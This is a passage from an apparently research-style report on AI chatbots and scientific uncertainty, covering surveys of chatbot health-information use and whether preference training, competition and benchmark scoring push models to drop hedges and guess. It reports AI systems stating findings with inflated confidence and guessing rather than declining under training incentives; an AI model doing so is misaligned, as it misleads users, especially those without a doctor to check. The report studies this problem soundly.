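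It is less clear whose beliefs would move most. Wu and colleagues found that people with weak initial views moved further, which would make beliefs about unfamiliar findings the most sensitive to wording. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) instead found the largest moves among people who had been nearly certain and whom the AI contradicted. In that study, 377 people judged from photographs whether strangers were over 21. They stated a probability, saw an AI recommendation that gave no indication of its reliability, and could then revise their estimate. Across 60,252 pairs of estimates, the average move towards the AI was 7 percentage points, though people whose firm view it confirmed barely moved. People may easily give up certainty about a stranger's age, whereas they have reasons for their firm opinions about public questions. Beliefs about health could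 follow either pattern, depending on whether they come from a half-remembered headline or from years of conviction.

Wu and colleagues' five-point figure is the most useful estimate of how much a hedge changes belief, because it comes from a before-and-after measure on a 100-point scale and from the same kind of edit that AI systems make. But the figure combines results for facts and opinions. The hedges tested, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer", also cast more doubt than most scientific hedges, such as "may". Deleting one "may" from a summary would probably change a reader's belief by less than five points, though the change might be larger for a reader with no prior view.

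## Surveys and usage records of chatbots as a source of health and science information

AI systems that omit scientific uncertainty can change what the public believes only if many people read their answers. Most of the evidence on how many do comes from surveys of American adults, and most of it concerns health. Estimates of the share who use AI for health information range from about 27% to 60%, depending largely on how the pollster asks. The surveys agree much more closely on regular use, and in several of them about a fifth of respondents ask AI about health at least once a week.

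### The share of adults who use AI for health

In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 US adults whether they ever use "an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot", and 51% said yes. Pew then asked those users whether they ever use chatbots for each of eight health and medical reasons. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, report that 34% of all adults chose at least one, which is about 90 million of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States.

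In a poll published in March, KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, asked people where they had sought information or advice about their physical or mental health in the past year. In a second poll, published in June, KFF (2026) asked how often people use AI tools or chatbots "to find health information and advice". NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked about AI and health in October 2025, and Burke-Garcia (2025) reports the results in *AI Is Changing How Americans Access Health Information*.

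| Survey | Dates | Adults | What people reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NORC (Burke-Garcia) | 9–13 October 2025 | 1,096 | Having used AI at least once to get health information | 27% |
| KFF, first poll | 24 February–2 March 2026 | 1,343 | Having sought health information or advice from an AI tool or chatbot in the past year | 32% |
| KFF, second poll | 7–31 May 2026 | 2,480 | Using AI tools or chatbots for health information at least occasionally | about 60% |
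| Pew (Kikuchi and colleagues) | 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 | Ever using chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |

KFF's second figure is almost twice its first, though they are only about ten weeks apart. The change in the question is a better explanation than growth in use. The first poll counted people who remembered looking something up within the past year. The second set no time limit and offered "occasionally" as an answer, which could fit someone who had asked a chatbot a single question about a rash. Growth can't explain the gap because the figures for social media differ in the same way. In the first poll, about as many people had turned to social media for health information as to AI. In the second, about 60% used social media for this at least occasionally, and KFF had already measured a similar share in July 2025.

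The 60% is also higher than the 51% who told Pew a few weeks later that they use a chatbot for any purpose. "AI tools or chatbots" is a broader phrase than Pew's, and some people may have counted the AI-written answers that appear above web search results. Others may have tried a chatbot once or twice and not think of themselves as users. About a third is therefore the better estimate of how many people knowingly turn to chatbots for health information, and 60% is closer to the share who have ever received a health answer from AI and noticed it.

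Surveys from 2025 differ in much the same way. In the month that NORC found 27%, Pew asked how often people get health information from chatbots, and only 59% chose "never", according to EMARKETER's *Consumers are skipping AI chatbots for health advice*. That leaves about 41% who got such information at least rarely. In June 2025 the polling company Verasight asked half its sample about "an artificial intelligence tool" and the other half about "a large language model". Verasight's *Nearly half of Americans didn't use any AI health tools* reports that 52% of the first group had used one for health information in the past year. In the second group, the figure was 49%, according to Verasight's *Half of Americans didn't turn to large language models for health questions*. In both groups, about a fifth of people said they had used AI "just once or twice", and they might have answered "no" to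 a yes-or-no question.

### Regular users

KFF's second poll found that 20% of adults use AI for health information at least once a week, including 7% who use it every day. Rock Health, a venture fund that invests in digital health, polled 8,000 adults in December 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *AI chatbot use for health information up 16% from 2024*, 32% used chatbots for health information and 64% of those did so at least weekly, which is also about 20% of adults. Verasight's figures for weekly use, from six months earlier, were 15% and 17%.

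Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports a higher number, with more than a quarter of Americans having used AI for medical information in the past week. The two results are compatible, because some people who use AI for health only once a month or a few times a year will do so in any given week. If a third of KFF's monthly users and a tenth of its occasional users did so in a particular week, the total would be about 26%.

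KFF also asked its frequency question in June 2024, so its figures are a good guide to growth. Between 2024 and 2026, the share using AI for health at least monthly rose from 17% to 29%, and the share who never do fell from 63% to 41%. Daily use rose only from 6% to 7%, so nearly all the growth was in weekly, monthly or occasional use. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, a follow-up to the October 2025 survey, is consistent with this pattern. It found the biggest increases among adults aged 45 and older and first-time users.

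All these samples are meant to represent the adult population, but people who join a survey panel and answer questions online may be more willing than others to try a chatbot. After refusals and dropouts at every stage, only about 3% of the people Pew originally approached answered its June survey. Pollsters weight the answers to match the population on traits such as age and education, and KFF also adjusts for how often people use the internet. These adjustments reduce the risk of bias but don't eliminate it.

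### What people ask about

Pew's eight reasons include both subjects people ask about and motives for using a chatbot. The table gives the share of chatbot users who chose each reason. The share of all adults who did is about half as large.

| Reason for using a chatbot | Share of chatbot users |
|---|---|
| To get health information quickly | 55% |
| To figure out what is causing symptoms | 50% |
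| To get information about treatments | 44% |
| To get health information at little or no cost | 43% |
| To learn more about a diagnosis from a doctor or other provider | 42% |
| To help understand lab results | 39% |
| To get information they are uncomfortable talking about | 35% |
| To help decide whether to see a doctor or other provider | 29% |

Questions about treatments relate most closely to research findings, since trials show whether a treatment works. Three surveys give similar estimates of how many people ask them. Pew's 44% of chatbot users is about 22% of adults. In KFF's first poll, 19% of adults had used AI in the past year to understand and compare treatment options for their physical health. EMARKETER's *Consumer use of AI for health questions doubles* reports Rock Health's finding that 59% of people who use chatbots for health had sought treatment options for a known diagnosis,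 which is also 19% of adults.

The same Rock Health survey found that 55% of these users check facts about prescription drugs and their side effects, and 46% ask about lifestyle and preventive care. Advice about diet and exercise often relies on observational studies, so a chatbot can omit more legitimate uncertainty from these answers than from answers about a well-tested drug. But many health questions have little to do with any particular study. PBS describes an assistant principal in Alabama who used AI to understand her lab results after seeing a specialist, and who regularly asks chatbots whether an ailment is worth taking time off work for. An answer that omits uncertainty could mislead her about her own case without affecting her view of what science has found.

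#### Science apart from health

Chatbot use for other kinds of science is much less well measured. The closest category in Pew's February 2026 survey is searching for information, at 42%, according to ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026). That category could include both questions about climate change and searches for a shop's opening hours. Medical advice and diet or fitness information were each at 20%.

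ABC describes these figures as percentages of chatbot users, but they seem more likely to be percentages of all adults. If ABC were right, most chatbot users would not use chatbots to search for information, and only about 10% of adults would have gotten medical advice from them four months before Pew found 34% using them for health. Even as a share of all adults, 20% is well below 34%, probably because people recall fewer uses when a question mentions "medical advice" once than when it lists eight reasons. A survey with only one line about science would probably miss many people for the same reason.

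The results also cover only the United States. Some Americans turn to chatbots because a doctor's visit is expensive, so the figures may not hold in places where seeing a doctor is free or where there are far fewer doctors.

#### Company records

Companies that run chatbots can count conversations without relying on anyone's memory. Their records could also show how often people ask about a new study or paste in a paper, which surveys measure poorly. But counting conversations by subject requires sorting them, usually with another model, and the boundaries between subjects are a matter of judgement. A question about protein after a long run could count as health, fitness or cooking, and a student's question about vaccines could count as health or homework. A broad definition of health will produce a large total, much of which has nothing to do with medical evidence.

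Surveys count people, while usage records count accounts and messages. One person can send fifty messages about the same headache, and a family can share an account. A single company's records also leave out people who use only its competitors. In Rock Health's survey, 23% of respondents used ChatGPT for health information and 15% used Gemini, so even complete records from OpenAI would miss part of the 32% who used any chatbot. Surveys are therefore better for estimating how many people a change in wording could reach, and records are better for estimating how many answers each person reads.

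### Trust in the answers

People who use chatbots for health information mostly like the answers they get. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 47% of them consider the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and 5% not too or not at all helpful. In KFF's first poll, 92% of those who had asked about physical health were at least somewhat satisfied with the quality of the answers, but only 19% were very satisfied.

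Reported trust depends more on the answers a pollster offers. KFF found that 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trust it "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information. Gallup, which offered a neutral answer, found that 33% of recent users trust the health information they get from AI and about another third are neutral. Many users probably trust AI enough to consult it without having a strong opinion of its reliability. In the NORC survey, 6% of adults said they trust AI more than their own health care provider, and another 15% said they trust it as much.

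KFF found that only 18% of people who had not used AI for physical health trust it. Good experiences might explain some of the gap between users and non-users, but people who already trusted AI were also more likely to try it. Pew found that 60% of adults who are more excited than concerned about AI use chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who are more concerned. More confident answers therefore tend to reach people who are already inclined to accept them.

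In its second poll, KFF found that 69% of adults who use AI for health at least monthly are confident that they can tell true health information from false when it comes from AI, compared with 51% of those who use it occasionally or never. The share of all adults who are not confident fell from 56% in 2024 to 44% in 2026. This does not necessarily mean that people have become better at spotting false information. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, people could tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones only slightly better than by guessing.

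### Checking and seeing a doctor

Many people see a doctor after asking a chatbot. In KFF's first poll, 58% of those who had used AI for physical health said they followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42% of those who had used it for mental health. The physical health users who did not report following up make up about 12% of all adults. In a survey West Health ran with Gallup, 84% of recent users still saw a provider. KFF asked specifically about following up after using AI, whereas many of the visits in the West Health survey may have been for other reasons.

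Patients may also leave a follow-up visit without having checked the chatbot's answer. Someone might see a doctor about a sore knee and never mention what the chatbot told them about turmeric. Many people use chatbots after an appointment to learn more about a diagnosis, when it may be too late to ask the doctor. Claims about food, exercise and supplements are the least likely to come up, because people can act on them without a prescription.

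Gallup found that a smaller share of recent users, 14%, had not seen a provider in the past 30 days because of the information or advice they received from AI. Whether this was a mistake depends on the complaint, since someone who is correctly told that a cold will pass doesn't need a visit.

There is less evidence on whether people check an answer against another source. According to the Washington AI Network's release, more than a quarter of Americans had acted on an AI answer without checking it in the past week, but this covers answers on any subject. KFF asked detailed questions about checking in its second poll, but only of people who use social media for health. Of these, only 36% follow up with a doctor and 35% consult another online source at least most of the time. These figures are not evidence about chatbots, because a chatbot user has often seen an answer with links rather than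 a stranger's post, and could be more or less inclined to check it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who read unhedged AI answers seldom searched the web themselves, even though they knew they were in a study.

### Age, income and access to care

Young and well-off Americans are the most likely to use chatbots for health. The figures below are from Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey.

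| Group | Share who use chatbots for health |
|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 44% |
| Ages 30–49 | 40% |
| Ages 50–64 | 32% |
| Ages 65 and over | 17% |
| Upper income | 48% |
| Middle income | 33% |
| Lower income | 28% |
| Four-year college degree or more | 44% |
| High school or less | 23% |

The income gap is smaller for regular use. KFF's second poll found that about three in ten adults across income and education groups use AI for health at least monthly. Poorer people may be less likely to try a chatbot but more likely to keep using it if they do.

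Reasons for using AI for health information also differ by income and age. In KFF's first poll, 32% of users with household incomes below $40,000 said that being unable to afford a provider was a major reason, compared with 19% of all users. Among users under 30, 38% gave not having a regular provider or not being able to get an appointment as a major reason, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and older. Among uninsured adults, 30% had used AI for mental health, compared with 14% of insured adults, but KFF found no difference by insurance for physical health. About 21% of all adults under 30 had asked AI about their physical health and then not followed up with a doctor, roughly twice the share among older adults.

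An overconfident answer may therefore do the most harm to people who are not the heaviest users. If a chatbot says a supplement "prevents" a disease when the evidence shows only that it may, a well-off graduate can ask a doctor about the claim, but someone who used the chatbot because they couldn't afford a doctor has no doctor to correct it. NORC's follow-up also found that people without regular access to care trusted AI slightly more.

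### AI summaries in search results

In KFF's first poll, 68% of adults had used a search engine for health information or advice in the past year, more than twice the share who had used AI. Many search engines now put an AI-generated summary at the top of the results, so KFF suggests that much of the public may be getting health information from AI without setting out to use it. Eight in ten adults said they come across AI-generated content of some kind at least several times a week.

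The 68% is an upper limit on how many people could have seen a summary on a health search, and it can't be added to the 32% because many people do both. How many saw one depends partly on how often such searches produce a summary, but even at a modest rate, most people who search regularly would see at least one. If one health search in five produced a summary, someone who made ten unrelated searches in a year would have an 89% chance of seeing at least one. The rate has a much larger effect on how many summaries each person sees, and so on how often a claim missing its hedge could influence them.

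People may also treat an AI summary in search results differently from a chatbot's answer, because they did not choose to consult an AI system and may not notice that one wrote the summary. The other results just below make checking easier, but a short answer may satisfy people before they read further. The automatic advice in Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz made people less willing to say "I don't know", but nobody taking the quiz was worried about a symptom, so summaries in real health searches could make people either more or less willing to say it.

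### Use and belief

None of these surveys recorded the wording of the chatbots' answers. Someone who told Pew that they use chatbots for information about treatments might have read a careful account of three conflicting trials or an unqualified statement that a drug works. The rates of inflated certainty and overgeneralisation in tests of summaries don't measure how often chatbot users read such unqualified statements, because those tests started from a paper or a report, and most people probably start with a question.

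The surveys also did not measure what people believed before and after reading an answer. At most, they compared users with non-users. KFF reports that adults who use social media or AI chatbots at least weekly for health information are more likely than others to endorse false claims about vaccines. This does not show that chatbots spread those claims, because the comparison combines chatbots with social media, where such claims are common, and because people who already distrust doctors may be more likely to look elsewhere for advice. KFF also found more belief in vaccine myths among people without a trusted health care provider, and lack of access to care is one of the reasons people give for using AI. A better test would survey the same people before and after they began using chatbots for health information. Researchers would still need the text of the conversations to determine whether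 missing hedges contributed to any change in belief.

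## Whether user feedback and competition push AI systems away from hedging

Developers have some control over how often their models drop a hedge. Belem and colleagues got an improvement just by asking models to preserve certainty. Whether developers make the effort depends partly on what users reward. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, gives the pessimistic view in a strong form: human raters penalise answers that admit uncertainty, so training on their judgements produces chatbots that sound sure of things they don't know. The essay offers no new data, and its argument depends on several claims that need separate evidence:

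1. People who compare two answers mark down the one that hedges.
2. Reward models learn to do the same.
3. Released chatbots hedge less because of this training.
4. Users leave products that hedge for products that don't.

There is reasonable evidence that the first claim is true to a small degree. The evidence for the second and third comes mainly from older or smaller models, and almost nobody has tested the fourth.

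### How votes become a reward

A rater who picks answer A over answer B doesn't say how much better it is. To turn many such choices into scores, developers commonly assume that each answer has a hidden score, *r*, and that only the difference between the two scores matters:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

If the scores are equal, each answer wins half the time. A 1-point lead gives an answer a 73% chance of winning, and a 2-point lead gives it an 88% chance. The training program adjusts the reward model until its scores make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The formula doesn't specify what makes an answer good, so the scores can come to reflect anything that tends to go with winning, such as accuracy, length, bullet points or the absence of "may".

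### What raters mark down

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou and colleagues searched for hedges and emphatic phrases in four datasets of human and synthetic preferences used to train an openly available reward model. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. When raters compared a hedged text with a plain one, they chose the hedged text about 9% less often than the plain one. That means they chose the plain text between 52% and 55% of the time, depending on how one reads the 9%.

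The raters seem to have mildly disliked hedging without favoring emphasis. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in preferred ones (2.72%), and plain texts beat emphatic ones by about the same margin as they beat hedged ones. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that readers' beliefs moved furthest after plain statements.

The comparison doesn't show that the hedges caused the losses. A model may hedge more when its answers are worse, so raters could have been rejecting poor answers that happened to contain hedges. A better test would give raters the same answer with and without the hedges.

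Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (*Feedback Forensics*, 2025) studied a larger range of traits in 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The votes date from June to August 2024. For each pair of answers, the model Gemini 2.5 Flash judged which one showed more of a trait, such as confidence, or judged that the trait didn't apply. The researchers then compared these judgments with the votes.

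Their main measure, strength, is relevance multiplied by kappa. Relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer showed more of the trait than the other. Kappa measures how strongly the votes in those pairs favoured the trait. It ranges from −1 (the answer with more of the trait always lost) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (that answer always won). The last column below converts kappa into a win rate.

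| Trait | Relevance | Strength | Approximate win rate where relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 71% | +0.17 | 62% |
| More factually correct | 30% | +0.11 | 68% |
| More confident statements | 43% | +0.10 | 62% |
| Acknowledges limitations or uncertainty more | 27% | −0.05 | 41% |
| Refuses to answer | 7% | −0.05 | 13% |

Only about a quarter of the pairs were relevant, and in those the more hesitant answer won about 41% of the time. If every pair had been relevant, a strength of −0.05 would mean that it won 47.5% of the time. Visitors voted against refusals far more strongly than against hesitancy, although refusals were rare. They also chose the more accurate answer at a higher rate than they chose the more confident one, at least when Gemini judged accuracy.

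Findeis and colleagues found almost no penalty for acknowledging uncertainty when they ran the same analysis on MultiPref, in which experts and non-experts judged the same 10,000 pairs, and on PRISM, a collection of conversations focused on controversial and value-laden topics. Acknowledging uncertainty had a strength of +0.01 in MultiPref and −0.01 in PRISM. More confident statements did better in both, at +0.06 and +0.10 respectively. Raters preferred confidence more consistently than they disliked admitted uncertainty.

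All these figures are correlations, and the researchers say they cannot tell why people voted as they did. In the Arena data, answers that Gemini labelled as more confident also tended to be the ones it labelled as more accurate, so people who voted for them might have cared only about accuracy. The uncertainty label, "Acknowledges own limitations", is also broad enough to cover a chatbot saying it can't browse the internet, which has little to do with scientific uncertainty.

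The labels are also less reliable than readers might assume from the narrow confidence intervals. When two of the researchers labelled 101 pairs themselves, they agreed little better than chance on whether confidence was relevant to a pair (kappa 0.10). However, where both found it relevant, Gemini usually matched their combined choice. The researchers did not check the uncertainty label this way. They also did not separate questions about science or health from the rest, and people may judge a hedge about a drug differently from one about a holiday itinerary.

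### From votes to released chatbots

Zhou and colleagues tested the second claim by giving the open reward model short answers to questions about capital cities. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. By the formula above, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged answers means a plain answer would beat a hedged one more than 99% of the time. The raters whose choices trained the model had preferred plain text by only a few percentage points.

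The difference may be partly because these test answers contained little besides the opening phrase, so the phrase determined almost the entire score. In a long answer, other qualities would also affect the score. The result comes from a single small reward model, and commercial developers, who keep theirs private, may have corrected the problem. Still, it shows that a reward model can penalise hedging much more heavily than the people who supplied the votes.

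Training can then magnify even a modest penalty for hedging. Developers usually limit how far the chatbot may drift from its earlier behaviour, and a number called β sets the strength of that limit. If this kind of training reached its theoretical optimum, it would multiply the odds of a hedged answer against an otherwise identical plain one by e^(−*d*/β), where *d* is the reward lost by hedging. If raters prefer the hedged answer 41% of the time, *d* is about 0.36. A chatbot that initially hedged half the time would then end up hedging 41% of the time with β at 1, but only about 3% of the time with β at 0.1, a much looser limit. Real training stops short of this optimum, and a reward for accuracy could offset the penalty.

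The most direct evidence on the third claim comes from comparing models before and after training on human preferences. Zhou and colleagues asked several models to answer questions and say how certain they were. Two early versions of GPT-3, one with only pretraining and one with further training on example replies, used more hedges than emphatic phrases. A later version trained on human preferences used more emphatic phrases than hedges. The Llama 2 models showed the same shift between their pretrained and chat versions.

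This can happen even if raters don't like emphasis, because the prompts asked for some expression of certainty, which discouraged plain statements, and the reward model scored emphatic phrases well above hedges. Without such a prompt, about 95% of the answers contained no expression of certainty. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and the versions may have differed in other ways, so the comparison supports the third claim but doesn't prove it.

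A more recent case points the other way. In 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in Chatbot Arena and released a different version to the public. Findeis and colleagues compared the two on the same prompts. The Arena version was longer in nearly every pair (strength +0.97), used more bold text (+0.96) and had a more enthusiastic tone (+0.95). The two versions barely differed in how often they acknowledged uncertainty (−0.03). If Meta adjusted the Arena version to win votes, as its style suggests, the adjustment changed much of how the model wrote but had little effect on how often it hedged. This may be because the model already hedged rarely.

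Findeis and colleagues also compared ten newer models with GPT-4o. They repeated the labeling with Claude Haiku 4.5 because the labels depended on which model assigned them. Gemini 3.1 Pro acknowledged uncertainty less than GPT-4o by both sets of labels (−0.04 and −0.17). GPT-5.3 Chat acknowledged it more (+0.02 and +0.20), and Claude Opus 4.7 slightly more (+0.02 and +0.07). If user feedback were steadily removing hedges, all three companies' models should have moved in the same direction.

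Two results from earlier in the report also conflict. The decline in medical disclaimers that Sharma and colleagues measured fits the third claim, although companies might have removed disclaimers deliberately because users found them repetitive. But Belem and colleagues found that when GPT-5.4 wrote in a newspaper style, it toned down scientific findings about twice as often as it strengthened them. OpenAI has used human preferences in training for years, so any pressure from those preferences doesn't prevent a leading model from erring towards caution.

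### Competition between advisers

Economists and psychologists studied this problem in human advisers before chatbots existed. Customers who can't judge the quality of advice may treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. Advisers then have a reason to sound surer than their competitors, and those who admit their doubts lose business. Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, tested this with volunteers who sold advice on matters such as the weight of a person in a photograph. The advisers were overconfident even without competition, and more so when they had to compete for customers.

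In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) question the assumption that customers dislike uncertainty. In 11 studies, 4,806 people received advice about uncertain events, such as the results of sports matches. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range, stated a probability or said that one outcome was "more likely" than another. When choosing between two advisers, people tended to pick the one whose advice was uncertain. An adviser can therefore sound confident while being open about how uncertain the outcome is.

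This distinction also helps to explain why participants in a study by Kim and colleagues became less willing to rely on a system that said "I'm not sure" but not on one that said "It's not clear". Most scientific hedges are about the evidence, so a chatbot that keeps them may lose fewer customers than one that often says it is unsure. It is less certain whether this holds for the word "may", which is vaguer than the ranges and probabilities that Gaertig and Simmons tested. Van der Bles and colleagues found that a vague statement of uncertainty reduced trust in a number much more than a range did.

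#### What happens when errors come to light

Confidence can hurt credibility once customers see mistakes. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, asked people to judge witnesses who turned out to be wrong about something. The error hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it, and a witness who had been unsure could end up more credible than a confident one.

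Zhou and colleagues saw a similar effect with an imaginary AI assistant called Marvin. In each of 50 rounds of a quiz on capital cities, participants chose whether to rely on Marvin's answer or look it up later, then learned whether they had chosen well. In one version, Marvin gave five wrong answers in emphatic language during the first 20 rounds and matched its wording to its accuracy after that. Players made the right choice in 86% of the later rounds. In another version, Marvin instead hedged five correct answers early on, and players recovered almost completely, choosing correctly in 98% of the later rounds. Each version had only about 25 players, but the size of the gap suggests that users find it harder to get past early overconfidence than early caution.

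If users saw errors this quickly, a developer would have good reason to avoid overconfidence. Programmers nearly do, since code that doesn't work usually fails within minutes. But people who ask about scientific findings seldom get the feedback that Jones and colleagues' participants needed before they would discount a bad adviser, so for most of these questions the conditions are closer to Radzevick and Moore's market than to Marvin's quiz.

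Doctors, journalists and academics test chatbots and publish the results, as in the *BMJ Open* audit of health answers, so users don't have to find every error themselves. Developers then have a reason to avoid errors that could damage their reputation, but this works best for gross errors. An auditor can easily show that a chatbot recommended a useless cancer treatment, but a summary that is accurate except for a missing "may" is unlikely to make the news.

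#### Whether users switch

The fourth claim also requires users to compare products and switch between them. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) report in *Beyond Benchmarks* that 82% of the 170 people who fully answered this part of their survey had used at least two chatbots in the past six months, and 53% had used three or more. The researchers describe switching costs as negligible. However, they recruited mainly through technology forums on Reddit and professional networks in late 2025, and about 80% of respondents used chatbots daily or almost daily. These respondents are enthusiasts, whereas an ordinary user may have one app and no plans to replace it.

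The survey asked people to rate nine reasons for choosing a product, including answer quality, speed, price and the interface, but it did not ask about hedging. ChatGPT stood out for its interface, Claude for the quality of its answers and DeepSeek for recommendations from other people. Ratings of answer quality could partly reflect a preference for confident answers, since people who can't check an answer may judge it by its tone. A direct test would give some users a version of a chatbot that keeps scientific hedges and others a version that drops them, then compare how many in each group still use it months later. Companies routinely run comparisons like this and could probably answer the question from their own records.

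### What happened to caution in human media

Social media offer a large natural comparison, because users there also reward some messages and ignore others. For *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion* (2024), Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues collected about 2.4 million distinct tweets about research findings, posted between 2017 and 2023, and scored the certainty of each with a model Pei and Jurgens had developed for scientific findings. More uncertain tweets got fewer retweets. About two thirds of the people in the dataset had posted more than once, so the researchers could compare tweets by the same person and separate the effect of wording from that of the author's popularity.

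However, tweets with different wording usually report different findings, and a firm result may be more interesting than a tentative one. Stavrova and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which a language model wrote high- and low-uncertainty messages. Participants were again less willing to share the uncertain ones. This is good evidence that hedging reduces sharing, but sharing is only loosely related to whether people trust or value what they read. Stavrova and colleagues cite experiments in which a headline's accuracy affected whether people believed it but not whether they shared it. A chatbot's answer normally goes to one person, who asked for it and has no need to impress followers with it.

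News organisations seem more tolerant of caution. In *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), Adams and colleagues randomly assigned 312 forthcoming press releases from nine press offices to have headlines and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence, an explicit statement about whether the study could show a cause, both or neither. Journalists covered 55% of the releases assigned to matched claims and 55% of the others. They covered 53% of those assigned a statement about cause and 56% of those without one. Press offices didn't always make the agreed changes, which would hide part of any effect, and a trial of this size could miss a drop of several percentage points. But it found no sign of the large drop in coverage that press officers might fear, and Bott and colleagues likewise found that caveats did not make stories less interesting to readers.

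The two results differ partly because different people were choosing. A journalist considers whether a study is worth reporting and can make the headline more dramatic later, while someone scrolling through tweets reacts to the wording in a second or two. Chatbot users make both kinds of judgement. They click a thumbs-up button about as quickly as people retweet, but their decision to pay for another month probably depends more on whether the product has been useful.

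### Tests that reward guessing

Developers also compete on public tests, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that their scoring can discourage caution even when no users are involved. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it says "I don't know" to the other 40, and about 70 if it guesses.

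They propose stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. Answering then raises a model's score on average only if its probability of being right, *p*, is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, each wrong answer loses 3 points. The model that guesses would get 70 right and 30 wrong, for a score of −20, while the one that admits ignorance would still score 60.

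OpenAI, where three of the paper's four authors worked, illustrated the problem with two of its models on a test of obscure facts. The older model, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older model looks slightly better on accuracy alone, though it made almost three times as many errors.

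Automatic graders that look for the correct name or date discourage models from withholding an answer more than from hedging. They would usually give "It was probably 1912" the same full marks as "It was 1912". Few of these tests check whether a summary preserves a study's limits, but training for them could still encourage a general habit of answering firmly.

Companies under the same pressure have also built models that guess at very different rates. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often a model guesses instead of declining when it can't answer a question correctly. Its November 2026 report, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, gave a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon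 at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Different effort settings may account for some of the spread, but a range from 4% to 59% makes it hard to argue that competition forces every developer to build a model that guesses. It also shows that declining to answer and hedging are separate behaviors. Earlier Gemini models had some of the most confident tones in Findeis and colleagues' comparison, and Gemini 3.5 Flash inflated the certainty of about half of the findings it rewrote as news. Nobody has yet tested whether the Gemini 4 models, which rarely guess, also preserve hedges such as "may" when they report scientific findings.

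### Pressures towards hedging

In Awan and colleagues' survey, the two most common frustrations in 329 written comments were hallucination and content filtering, which includes refusals to discuss a subject. A developer could respond to complaints about false answers by making its model more willing to express doubt, but if the model did so by declining more questions, it might worsen the frustration with filtering. A hedged answer avoids some of this conflict because it still gives the user some information.

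Better hedging is also becoming technically easier. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained small open models to attach a confidence score to each sentence. The models earned more reward when the score matched how often they gave the same answer on repeated attempts. They also had to predict how well their scores would match, and the training gave extra weight to good answers for which that prediction was accurate. A second model then replaced the scores with suitable hedges, using phrases that people had rated for how much confidence they conveyed.

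Training by Liu and colleagues raised Llama 3.1 8B from 0.60 to 0.82 and Qwen3 8B from 0.54 to 0.83, on a scale where 1 means that a model's wording perfectly matches its consistency. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with a prompt designed to help. After training, the two small models still answered at least as many questions correctly. They were trained on a single set of trivia questions but also improved on nine other sets, including mathematics and science. Developers who improve hedging for commercial reasons in one field, such as programming, might therefore also improve it in fields where users can't see the errors.

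The method matches the wording to how consistently the model gives an answer, not to the strength of the evidence. If the claim that a vitamin prevents colds appears often in a model's training data, the model will repeat it consistently and, by this measure, should state it firmly.

Liu and colleagues also asked three graduate students to compare hedged answers from their new method with those from an earlier one on 120 examples. The students preferred the new answers at least 95% of the time on variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit to the situation. The earlier method was easy to beat, since it produced sentences such as "It is quite likely that the producer of 'Compliance' is unknown to me." More importantly, the students never saw an answer without hedges. Their ratings show that people who have to read hedges prefer well-written ones, but not whether users would choose hedged answers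 over plain ones.

Developers' published rules favour expressing uncertainty, within limits. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave, has ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, but unnecessary caveats are listed among the ways to be unhelpful. Developers can use such rules directly in training by instructing raters to follow them or having another model apply them. Zhou and colleagues suggest training raters to notice their own bias against uncertainty, and DeVilling would have raters penalise unjustified assertions. Written rules don't guarantee the intended behaviour, as GPT-5's score in Liu and colleagues' tests shows.

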